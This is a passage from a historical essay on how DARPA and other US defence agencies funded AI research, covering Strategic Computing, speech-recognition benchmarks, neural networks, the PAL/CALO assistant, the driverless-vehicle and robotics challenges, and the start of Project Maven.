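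The project lasted about ten years and cost a little over 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. It produced working parallel machines and software for them, but few companies adopted either, and it did not achieve the general reasoning its planners hoped for. Roland and Shiman credit it with improving Japan's research base in computing, but conclude that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the same decade.

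Japan's civilian ministry fell short of a similar goal at about the same time, which makes it less likely that military demand stopped DARPA from getting its general expert system. Both programmes assumed that intelligence would come from large stores of explicit rules and fast machines to search them, and that assumption may have been wrong. The comparison has limits because the ministry wanted commercial results and might have put its own pressure on researchers, although it had not promised military applications such as a robot scout or a pilot's assistant.

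### From machine intelligence to fast computers

By the late 1980s DARPA's leaders could see that Strategic Computing would not produce the machine intelligence it had promised. Stephen Squires, who managed the research on computer design, considered proposing a second Strategic Computing programme. DARPA instead moved its effort into high-performance computing, a government-wide programme to build much faster machines for scientific and other numerical problems. The agency never formally announced that it had abandoned the earlier goal.

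The parallel computers had made better progress than the expert systems. The best known, Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, divided a problem among as many as 65,000 simple processors. DARPA had first wanted it for AI, but Squires saw that it could also do numerical work and paid for an improved model, which by 1988 could sustain between 2 billion and 10 billion operations a second on large problems.

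Military demand does not explain this change very well. When Congress cut the budget in 1986, Squires first dropped the defence contractors' projects that nobody else in the Department of Defense backed, because he wanted to keep designs with the widest range of uses. He protected the computer prototypes, whose funding fell by less than 4%, and cut the rest of his programme, including general software and programming tools, by 86%. DARPA thus kept supporting general-purpose technology, but in the form of hardware.

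Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Its managers produced useful components but could not combine them into a system, partly because they kept changing the plan and partly because many components did not exist when the work began. Even so, the historians think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme.

Roland and Shiman judge Kahn's model more realistic than Cooper's, because the state of the technology determined which applications were possible. Expert systems were good at planning, so planning tools succeeded. Computer vision lagged, and the land vehicle project's demand for it could not overcome that. For research at this stage, they recommend building a broad range of capabilities and leaving others to combine them.

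The two shells fit that verdict less well. The parts meant to do the reasoning never became generic enough for Kahn's plan to work. FRESH succeeded because its developers worked beside the people who would use it, which is closer to Cooper's thinking. Kahn was right that nobody could schedule discoveries, but his belief that general software was ready to build was also a forecast, and was no more reliable than Cooper's dates.

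## 1984 to 2011: Speech recognition, neural networks and software assistants

DARPA did not get its general expert system, but some much narrower assignments from the same years led to methods that spread far beyond their original use. The best-known example is speech recognition, which the agency took up again on a large scale in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. Arguments over scoring had spoiled the 1976 speech tests, so this time, the National Research Council reports, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed beforehand how to measure success.

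### The common task

They settled on what researchers now call common task evaluation, in which competing teams work on the same problem and an outsider scores them all. For speech it works like this:

1. The organisers record many people speaking, type out what each one said, and give the recordings and transcripts to every team. The teams build their systems with these shared data.
2. Everyone accepts one measure. The usual one is the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of words spoken, *S* the number the system got wrong, *D* the number it missed and *I* the number it added. If someone says "list all ships in the Gulf" and the system prints "list small ships in Gulf", one word is wrong and one is missing out of six, so the error rate is 33%.
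3. The organisers hold back some recordings that no team has heard. Each team runs its system on them, and the organisers score the output. A system that has merely memorised its training data will do badly.
4. The teams meet to explain what they did, then try again, usually a year later. Once the scores are good, the organisers set a harder task.

Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out the rules for an early round of testing, which used both shared recordings and live speakers. Pallett worked for the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that ran the tests with DARPA.

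The early task was narrow, with people asking questions about naval ships using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system got about 6% of the words wrong when a simple grammar limited which words could follow one another, and 29% without it. By the mid-1990s the best systems had cut these figures to about 3.6% and 17%. By then DARPA had also moved on to enquiries about air travel, newspaper articles read aloud, and telephone calls. The best systems got about 7% of the words wrong in the newspaper articles, but about 43% in ordinary telephone conversation.

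None of these later tasks was especially military. DARPA chose each one because it was a little harder than the last and its recordings were practical to collect, reasons that had more to do with research than with military need.

### Why learning beat hand-written rules

Most of the successful systems used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker intends, each of which produces a range of measurable sounds with different probabilities. To recognise a recording *A*, the system looks for the sentence *M* that makes

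P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*)

as large as possible. The first term is the probability that someone saying *M* would produce that recording, and the second is the probability that someone would say *M* at all. The system estimates both from training data, and an efficient search finds the best sentence without trying every possibility.

James Baker had brought this approach to Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s with Dragon, the program that Harpy's builders drew on. Dragon had no rules of English and no stored knowledge of its subject, which made it unusual in a department committed to both. The mathematics came from a different defence problem. The National Research Council credits it to L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces it to government-sponsored work on codes in the 1960s.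 Codebreaking is a very narrow task, but the method works for almost any sequence in which the thing of interest is hidden.

Common tasks gave statistical systems two advantages. When the organisers released more recordings, a statistical system could recalculate its probabilities automatically, whereas someone writing rules had to study the new mistakes and fix each one without breaking earlier fixes. Automatic scoring also let a team try a small change and keep it only if the errors fell. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, argues that research on speech and language was central to moving AI from hand-made rules to machine learning, and that common tasks were critical to the change. Liberman's organisation, the Linguistic Data Consortium, supplies the data for such tasks, so he is not neutral, but the results support his argument.

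Machine translation also moved from hand-written rules to statistics. The usual measure, BLEU, scores a program's translation from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations. In a 2005 government test of Arabic–English translation, Google's statistical system scored 0.51, while Systran, a long-established program built on such rules, scored 0.11. BLEU probably exaggerated the gap, because it gives lower scores to correct translations that use different words from the human ones, and systems trained on similar texts tend to use the same words. Even so, the gap was large enough that developers had little reason to keep writing rules for the tests.

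Rival methods disappeared quickly under this arrangement because every participant soon adopted whatever had worked best in the last round. The National Research Council thinks this may have narrowed the range of approaches. Some critics saw the annual tests as a sign that DARPA was losing interest in basic research. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009) still sought promising directions that nobody had adequately pursued or funded. DARPA's tests favoured a general method, but they made it risky to work on a different one that might take several years to catch up.

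The equipment troops received was modest. In Bosnia, DARPA supplied devices that turned spoken English phrases into their equivalents in Serbo-Croatian or Russian. A later programme, TRANSTAC, aimed to let troops and local people hold free two-way conversations (Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2008). Commercial products of the 1990s were also narrow. The brokerage Charles Schwab used DARPA technology in a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities.

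### Looking for terrorist networks

Another narrow request led to a general method for learning from databases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA started Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD), a programme to find terrorist networks in many kinds of records. Researchers had to identify people, places and organisations, map the known links between them, and predict the missing ones.

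According to *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), earlier probabilistic models worked on fixed lists of features, such as a person's age and income, and could not represent objects and the relations between them. The most influential result of EELD was the probabilistic relational model, which learns from a whole database how likely one relationship is, given the others. For example, if two people have shared an address and often call the same number, the model can estimate whether they belong to the same group. Researchers later built on such methods to extract facts from news stories and web pages.

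Daphne Koller's group at Stanford developed the models. She had started the work before the attacks, in a DARPA programme whose other researchers mostly used symbolic logic. The programme manager, Dave Gunning, gave her some money anyway. Her results persuaded him and his colleagues to write probabilistic methods into the call for EELD proposals. The military problem was a good test of the method and brought it more funding, but the idea came from Koller, whom Gunning had allowed to depart from the programme's plan.

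Alspector and Dietterich see this as typical of DARPA, which they say sets a precise goal and leaves the means open. Both men had worked on DARPA projects, and a DARPA programme manager helped organise their article. Even so, their examples show that a narrow goal does much less harm to general research when the sponsor doesn't also prescribe the method.

### Neural networks

The military supported neural network research at both the start and end of its long decline. The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron work, also helped fund the 1986 paper that made backpropagation widely known. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams thanked the office and the System Development Foundation in the paper for financial support. The foundation was private, but its money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which had grown out of Newell's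 air-defence simulations at RAND. The Navy did not order a device in return, and backpropagation was a fully general method. Pomerleau later used it to train ALVINN.

By the summer of 1987 neural networks were fashionable, and a meeting in San Diego drew about 2,000 people. Jasper Lupo of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office asked for papers on possible research and received almost 300. He then paid for a national review, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988 and whose panels heard about 250 presentations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) records that the physicist Richard Feynman asked three questions that people repeated throughout the review: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew this, and how well other techniques did the same job. Heilmeier, who had put similar questions to AI researchers in the 1970s, sat on the steering committee.

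The review's formal purpose was to find uses in defence systems and draw up a five-year plan. One panel surveyed 77 applications. In a typical application, a network learned to tell a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor, as a stand-in for finding mines. It took 60 measurements from each sonar echo and passed them through a hidden layer of up to 24 units. After about 30,000 training trials on 104 echoes, it correctly identified 90% of another 104, about as well as human operators. A second network, which used the same learning method to identify ten English vowels spoken by 67 people, made as many errors as the best conventional program.

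These results supported the claim that one method could handle very different signals, but they did not settle Feynman's last question, whether it was better than the alternatives. The reviewers still thought networks might eventually handle vision, speech and robotics without special software for each application. They found that researchers had done most of the work without funding, on cheap personal computers, and warned that without better equipment the field might "once again drift off into the wilderness".

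The study recommended spending about $400 million over eight years, according to Popular Science's *From the archives*. In November 1988 DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That was a little under half the recommended annual rate. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* lists the initial applications as sonar, continuous speech and automatic target recognition. Much of the money was for comparing neural networks with older statistical classifiers on speed, accuracy and cost. DARPA was therefore funding narrow tests of a general method, partly to decide whether the method deserved more money.

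Alspector and Dietterich report that the networks were clearly superior in these tests and that DARPA extended the programme to eight years in all. Joshua Alspector had sat on one of the review's panels. In the 1990s, however, researchers turned to other statistical methods that worked about as well and had firmer mathematical foundations. Speech recognition researchers kept using hidden Markov models. DARPA's funding for neural networks also declined until 2009, when it opened a programme in deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. DARPA's support for neural networks had a broad aim, but it was less steady than IPTO's support for symbolic AI in the 1960s.

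### An assistant that learns

In July 2003 DARPA returned to a much more general aim. DARPA (2003) announced contracts with SRI and Carnegie Mellon for a programme called Perceptive (later Personalized) Assistant that Learns, or PAL, and said it expected the results to be valuable to the military, business and universities. SRI's part was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. It was supposed to reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and "respond robustly to surprise". SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the project at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. That was many times what DARPA had paid for its two general expert-system shells.

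CALO did general work in a fairly ordinary setting. It sorted email, arranged meetings, found documents, took notes and helped prepare slides for an office worker. Its developers had to make many separate learning programs improve one another. One program predicted which project an email belonged to, and another did the same for documents. If the user labelled an email "Project K", that one label could improve both programs. The first learned from the label directly. CALO then assumed that the files attached to the email probably belonged to Project K too, and passed them to the second program as new examples. When the second program revised its prediction for some other file, the first could use that to revise its prediction for the email the file was attached to.

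DARPA wanted proof that the assistants were learning. A notice in SAM Daily (2003) sought an independent evaluator to check how far the evidence supported each claim about the technology. CALO had to pass a yearly "go/no-go" test, which measured how much its performance improved after a week of use, so programmers could not raise the score simply by writing more knowledge into the system beforehand. The researchers sometimes found the tests a distraction. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* describes the difficulty of collecting enough data from an assistant that nobody could yet use fully in daily work.

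*Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007) reports a simpler comparison for RADAR, Carnegie Mellon's assistant. In a large experiment, one group of people used conventional software, another used RADAR with its learning switched off, and a third used RADAR with learning. Learning improved people's overall performance. The last two groups used the same assistant apart from the learning, so better menus cannot explain the improvement.

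The armed forces adopted only a small part of PAL. DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)* gives the program's military purpose as faster decisions and smaller command staffs. The Army's Command Post of the Future, a system that combines information from many sources on one display, received the part of CALO that learned procedures. Staff could teach it a routine, such as assembling the morning briefing, by showing it the steps. This component had a general ability to learn office routines, but it worked inside a system with a specific job and fell well short of an assistant that can cope with surprises.

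SRI spun out Siri as a company in 2007, with some of CALO's researchers among the founders. They built it on a lighter CALO tool that connected programs and services, and used little else from the project. Apple bought the company and put Siri on the iPhone in 2011. The founders had wanted users and businesses to teach Siri new procedures, but Alspector and Dietterich say that the product delivered "a more limited, but more robust, capability". A consumer product had to work for millions of people who would not spend a week training it. In this case a company narrowed a broad military research project to make a commercial product.

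### The dispute of 2005

While PAL was under way, many computer scientists thought DARPA was abandoning the kind of research that had built the field. By the agency's own figures, its spending on computer science rose from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% to 21% of the total. In May 2005 the prominent computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson protested in *Science*. Critics objected to secrecy, which kept out many students and foreign researchers, and to go/no-go reviews that could end a project after a year or so.

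DARPA told Congress that it was relying more on companies, more of its work had become classified since 2001, and some money had moved from basic research into weapons development. It also pointed out that Congress had ended Total Information Awareness, a controversial plan to search personal records for signs of terrorism, which had supported some university work. With these explanations, DARPA largely conceded the critics' point about universities, though it put part of the blame on Congress.

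The figures are weaker evidence about whether the research became narrower, because they show who received the money, not how they used it. PAL could be cited as evidence for either side. Gunning, who managed it by then, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that about half its funding went to some 20 universities and research centres. Its aim was long-term and unusually general. But it also had the yearly reviews that critics disliked, and most of the technology work went into assembling a system for the next review.

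The trend began before the war on terrorism. The National Research Council reports that DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic work in AI, fell from $35 million a year to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. The decline under way in 2005 looks like another shift, intensified by the war, in a long dispute between managers who trusted researchers and managers who wanted results by set dates.

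### Would the same methods have appeared anyway?

DARPA deserves only part of the credit for these advances. IBM's speech group under Frederick Jelinek, which continued after DARPA withdrew in 1976, did much to develop the statistical language models that later systems used. Several groups developed backpropagation or a similar method at about the same time, so the Navy's grant probably affected when the method appeared more than whether it did. More than 100 companies were working on neural networks around 1989. In the 1990s a group at AT&T built a multi-layered network for reading handwriting, a forerunner of the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. Software assistants also drew on civilian research. Some of the researchers behind Microsoft's help system for Office 97 had earlier worked on NASA-sponsored projects that estimated what pilots and flight engineers were trying to do.

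Companies were not very patient, however. Baker and his wife Janet joined IBM in 1975 and built a program that took about an hour to decode a sentence. They left in 1979 because IBM seemed reluctant to develop a simpler product to sell. They moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition within three years. The Bakers then founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, early products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. In 1997 it released a continuous dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary, and IBM rushed out a competitor a month later. IBM might have released one without Dragon, but presumably not so soon.

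Success depended partly on larger collections of data and faster computers, as Interactive AI Magazine notes in its summary of a history by Liberman and Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager who ran much of the work. Both would have come in time without DARPA. The common tasks would have been harder to replace, because a company that has spent millions on recordings has little reason to give them to its competitors, and even less to publish its error rate beside theirs. DARPA paid for the recordings and the tests, and groups such as AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part alongside its contractors. Public sponsorship probably brought the general methods forward by some years, more clearly in speech and translation than in neural networks.

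Very little of this required a military sponsor. The National Bureau of Standards already ran the tests, and a civilian agency could have paid for the recordings if Congress had given it the money. Alspector and Dietterich argue that DARPA is the only US agency that can fund an integrated project as large as PAL. If they are right, the defence budget mattered mainly because it was large and because DARPA's managers could spend it on an office assistant without a request from a commander.

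## 2004 to 2015: Prize contests for driverless vehicles and robots

The demand for driverless military vehicles came from Congress, which set a goal in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. The wording was "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio would have counted. DARPA asked for a vehicle that drove itself without human help, which was harder to achieve.

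According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), only a few groups were working on vehicles for rough ground, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. These groups were taking on harder and harder navigation problems and counting on faster computers to provide the speed later. DARPA thought military missions needed an average of at least 24 to 32 km/h, so it demanded full speed from the start. Before anyone entered, it narrowed the initial navigation problem to following closely spaced map points along an unpaved road. The report calls these "practical shorter term goals".

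### What a prize fixes

Congress had recently allowed DARPA to award cash prizes, and the agency first used this power for a contest between driverless vehicles. A prize specifies the result and lets entrants choose the method. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 229 km of desert fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours. Teams chose their own sensors and software, and the rules for the second race allowed tyres, treads or legs.

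For the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), DARPA had relied on one contractor, Martin Marietta. With a prize, one team's failure did not hold up the others, and DARPA paid only for success. Teams in the first two races could not charge their costs to the government, so they had to find sponsors. The second race cost DARPA about $7.8 million to run, plus a $2 million prize, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006). The total was less than Martin Marietta's first contract, even before adjusting for twenty years of inflation, but it excludes what the teams spent.

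Entrants for a prize still build for whatever the judges measure. DARPA limited this by keeping the route secret until two hours before the second race, so a program tuned to one stretch of road would have been little use. The organisers of its speech tests similarly held back recordings. Colonel Negron, who managed the contest, told AFCEA that if nobody won, DARPA would set the same challenge again 18 to 24 months later.

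### The desert races

DARPA received 106 applications for the first race, held on 13 March 2004. Fifteen vehicles qualified, but two withdrew before the start. Sandstorm, from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, went farthest, about 12 km, before it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck on an embankment. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle. A third overturned at its first right-angled bend, and a high-school team's entry hit a wall in the start area.

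DARPA called the event a success, largely because of the press coverage and the number of people who wanted to enter next time. Urmson, Baker and colleagues, who worked on Carnegie Mellon's later entry, give a better technical reason in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009): the leading vehicles had sustained speeds nobody had demonstrated before.

| | Grand Challenge, 2004 | Grand Challenge, 2005 | Urban Challenge, 2007 |
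|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 229 km of desert | 212 km of desert | About 84 km of streets on a former air base |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applications | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 qualified, 13 started | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 met the time limit | 6, of which 3 needed some human help |
| Winner | None | Stanley (Stanford), just under 6 hours 54 minutes | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), just over 4 hours |
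| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

The second desert race was held on 8 October 2005, only 19 months after the first. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, finished about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm.

DARPA gave each team 2,935 map points, each with a speed limit and a corridor width, so the vehicles did not have to plan a route. The race mainly tested whether software could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. Following the points blindly would probably not have been enough, because in the narrowest mountain pass a bank of earth reached into the corridor, and Stanley had to drive an average of 66 centimetres to one side of the centre line.

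### How Stanley learned what a road looked like

Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, which measured the shape of the ground. They could detect obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, far enough for a speed of 40 km/h, according to Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*. The team thought the vehicle would need to reach 56 km/h. A colour camera could see 70 metres ahead, but the look of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. The team's answer was to use the lasers to label the camera's pictures as the vehicle drove:

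1. The lasers identified a patch of clear ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead, and the software marked the same patch in the camera picture.
2. The software sorted the patch's pixels into a few typical colours and compared them with colours it had stored from earlier pictures.
3. If a new colour was close to a stored one, the software merged them. A stored average *a* from *m* pixels and a new average *b* from *n* pixels became (*ma* + *nb*) / (*m* + *n*). For example, a red level of 120 from 900 pixels and one of 140 from 100 pixels gave 122. This let the software follow slow changes in the light.
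4. If the new colour was unlike any stored one, the software added it. When the memory was full, it discarded the colour with the fewest pixels behind it. Old pixels counted for less as time passed.
5. More distant ground counted as drivable if its colour matched a stored one and it connected to the patch that the lasers had checked.

The software could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. But while the vehicle was still on pavement, the software wrongly classed the grass ahead as undrivable. The team therefore used the camera only to control speed. If the camera found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 40 km/h, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp,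 Kaehler and colleagues, 2006), by members of the same team, says more firmly that Stanley could not have won without the camera.

The team also borrowed Pomerleau's idea of learning from human driving. A person drove the vehicle over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the wheels as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles. The team tuned the laser software on these rough labels and used a better model of measurement errors. Together, these changes cut the share of drivable ground that the software mistook for obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002%.

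Using one sensor to produce training examples for another is a fairly general method. Nobody has to label the pictures, and engineers could try it wherever a reliable short-range sensor works beside a longer-range one. The ALV's most dependable program, by contrast, had the colours of one test site built into it. But Thrun and colleagues distinguish their problem from interpreting pictures in general, where no laser supplies part of the answer. Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA told Congress that Stanley's success with learning would affect other areas of machine learning "immediately and in the future", but a road race could not support so broad a claim.

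Stanley's builders had a public deadline and a demanding speed target, the same pressures that had narrowed the ALV's software. The deadline led them to leave out their radar, which had worked well in tests but kept stalling a computer during qualifying week, though they also judged that large obstacles were unlikely on the fast sections of the course. Otherwise the pressure seems to have done little harm. Computers, lasers and satellite positioning had improved greatly in twenty years, and the team had a complete prototype running nearly a year before the race. In December 2004 it drove about 1.6 km between serious failures, and by July 2005 about 32 km. A fixed date threatens good research much less when the main methods already work and need testing.

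### The Urban Challenge

DARPA (2006) announced its third contest as "simulated military supply missions" in a mock city, but in practice it tested everyday driving. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules while they merged, parked and took turns at four-way stops. They shared the streets of a former air base with one another and with 30 cars driven by professionals. Each team received a map two days in advance but learned which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before its start.

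DARPA added grants to the prize contest, giving eleven teams up to $1 million each, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* by PAVE, a Princeton student team. Congress had let DARPA's power to award cash prizes lapse, so the agency planned to give trophies until an under secretary of defence approved cash prizes, according to New Atlas.

Boss, the winner, was a Chevrolet Tahoe with 17 sensors. Its builders wrote the rules of the road into its software. At a junction, Boss recorded when each vehicle reached its stop line and let earlier arrivals go first. If no vehicle moved for ten seconds, it went ahead slowly.

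The team knew that it could not foresee everything, so it added a recovery routine that accepted a little more risk with each attempt. If Boss could not get along a lane, it aimed for a point slightly farther on, and then for others beyond that. Next it backed up to get a different view. If that failed too, it could turn round and take another route. If it had not moved a metre in five minutes, it tried a random manoeuvre. Boss needed the routine 17 times in the final, and the first step solved the problem in 14 of them. It also made two unnecessary U-turns, adding about 3 km, because it wrongly classified the road as blocked by traffic. The routine let Boss handle some situations that its builders had not specified, as long as another way of driving would solve them.

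Boss took 19 minutes less than Stanford's Junior. Urmson and colleagues acknowledge that the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, bumper-to-bumper traffic or drivers who meant to cause trouble. A team could therefore win without solving these problems, all of which a commercial driverless car has to handle.

### The taxis and the Army

Several of the leading engineers later did that work in companies. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless-car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, Boss's director of technology, joined and later led the project, which became the company Waymo.

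Some of the technology also moved from the contests into industry. Team DAD, a small team from Morgan Hill, California, put a rotating array of 64 laser sensors on its 2005 entry, which finished twelfth. The founders' company, Velodyne, developed the idea into a product, a 64-beam laser scanner that was Boss's main sensor in 2007. Urmson and colleagues also began adapting their software for Caterpillar's mining trucks.

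By September 2026, Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This is a great practical success for a system that can do only one family of tasks.

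The Army's efforts produced much less. DARPA expected technology from the races to reach Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a new family of vehicles. That plan included a package of sensors and software to let vehicles navigate by themselves. The package had met 95% of its requirements by its main design review, but in July 2011 the Army stopped work on it, saying it "did not warrant continued investment".

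Heidi Shyu, then the Army's head of acquisition, later admitted that the Army would fall well short of its goal for 2015. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The ground robots that the Army had found useful did particular jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs.

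The Army tried again in 2019 with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. It planned light, medium and heavy versions to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Soldiers riding nearby would control them at first, and the Army hoped better AI would eventually let one soldier control several, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The Army dropped that design in 2025 because of its complexity and rising cost. It then asked industry for commercial vehicles costing no more than $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

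Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026) reported that in autumn 2026 the Army announced a new command for autonomous warfare and ordered the creation of autonomous units. In November, Croxton noted in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (2026) that many of the American robots were still more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine was buying.

The Army's problem was in some ways harder than a taxi company's. A taxi company can choose its cities, map every street and avoid places where its cars do badly, but a combat vehicle may have to cross unmapped ground while an enemy tries to stop it. The Army also kept asking for more than it could get at an acceptable price. The Robotic Combat Vehicle failed as an ambitious design, and its replacement is cheaper and more commercial, so in this case cost and technical difficulty narrowed the system more than military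 preference did.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA's next large robot contest required robots to do a variety of tasks from the beginning. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and radiation kept workers from simple but urgent jobs such as opening valves. DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge the following year to find robots that could work in places built for people. It lent Atlas humanoid robots to several teams so they could concentrate on software.

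At the trials in December 2013, robots attempted eight tasks separately, with safety ropes to catch them if they fell. For the final in California in June 2015, DARPA removed the ropes and gave each robot one hour for a continuous course. The robot had to:

- drive a small vehicle to the site
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- complete a surprise task
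- cross rubble or clear a path through it
- climb some stairs

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The Korean university KAIST won in about 44 minutes with a robot named DRC-Hubo, ahead of the Florida research institute IHMC at about 50 minutes and Carnegie Mellon at about 55. Many other robots fell, some during simple tasks such as opening the door.

Remote human operators supplied much of the judgement. They studied the robot's sensor data and chose its next action, while the robot handled some of the movement itself. DARPA interrupted the communications link so that operators could not control every motion. Mechanical design also made up for weak software. DRC-Hubo could kneel and roll on wheels, and Carnegie Mellon's robot had tracks on its limbs, so both could avoid walking for much of the course.

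These were sensible ways to win, but they show that a varied test can require little general ability. Teams knew seven of the eight tasks well in advance and could prepare a routine for each. A robot with eight routines and a skilled operator is more versatile than a robot that only turns valves, yet it may be no better at a ninth task. As with the Pilot's Associate, DARPA had asked for breadth before the methods to achieve it existed. But the Robotics Challenge produced working machines, partly because people could do the thinking that the software could not.

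### Driving skill and a community of researchers

The driving contests directly rewarded narrow systems. Teams earned nothing for abilities the course did not require, and the best teams were careful to leave them out. But the secret routes and unpredictable traffic favoured software that could handle unfamiliar roads. This made the systems more general than the ALV, but not much more useful for anything except driving.

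DARPA has always given more weight to the people its contests attracted. In a look back at the first race, DARPA (2014) quotes an officer who said it "created a community of innovators". The 2005 applications offer some evidence for this, since 160 of the 195 applicants were new. But applying only shows interest, and most of the winners were not newcomers. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon took the first three places in 2005 and the first two in 2007, and both had built their AI laboratories with DARPA's open grants in the 1960s. The most successful outsider, a team funded by a Louisiana insurance company, came fourth in 2005. The contests probably depended more on decades of earlier research funding than their publicity suggested.

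The contests gave engineers from universities, carmakers and sensor firms a reason to build complete vehicles together. Within two years of the last race, some of these engineers were running Google's driverless car project. Congress had wanted driverless combat vehicles by 2015, but the clearest result of its prize money has been a civilian taxi service. Driverless cars would very likely have come without the contests. Dickmanns had already tested self-driving cars on German motorways, and carmakers were using radar to keep a car's distance from the one in front.

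## 2012 to 2022: Defence agencies apply commercial deep learning

Google's hiring of engineers from the driverless races was part of a wider shift in who led AI research. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, with a many-layered neural network. They trained it on graphics chips made for video games, using backpropagation, a method Hinton had helped popularise in 1986 with some Navy funding. Google hired all three the following year.

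JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Department of Defense, attributes the revival of neural networks to graphics chips, which made it possible to train much larger networks, and to the internet, which supplied huge collections of labelled pictures for training. The study also found that cutting-edge research was increasingly limited to large organisations with access to both the chips and the pictures.

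The Pentagon was no longer the biggest spender on AI. Its unclassified AI budget grew from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), while US venture capitalists put an estimated $8 billion into AI research in 2018. MIT Lincoln Laboratory cited an estimate of about $30 billion a year for AI research and development across industry, and advised the Defense Department to build on commercial technology and choose carefully where to spend its own money. These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. Best Practice AI repeats a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.4 billion for the department's 2017 spending on "artificial intelligence-related areas", which is still far below the $30 billion estimate for industry.

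### Project Maven

The department's best-known attempt to adapt commercial deep learning began with a backlog of drone video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time (AIwire, 2017). Much of the job was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Allen (2017) reports that a team working round the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and that nobody looked at most of the data.

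In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up a team under Shanahan to deal with this. Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), justified the project in broad terms, saying that the department had to use machine learning much more widely. The team's first task was narrow. It was to find and classify objects in video from tactical and medium-altitude drones, for the campaign against the Islamic State group. If that went well, the team would move on to other kinds of intelligence.

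Experts from industry and universities had advised the department to start this way, with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional mistake would not be disastrous. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the daily work, said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

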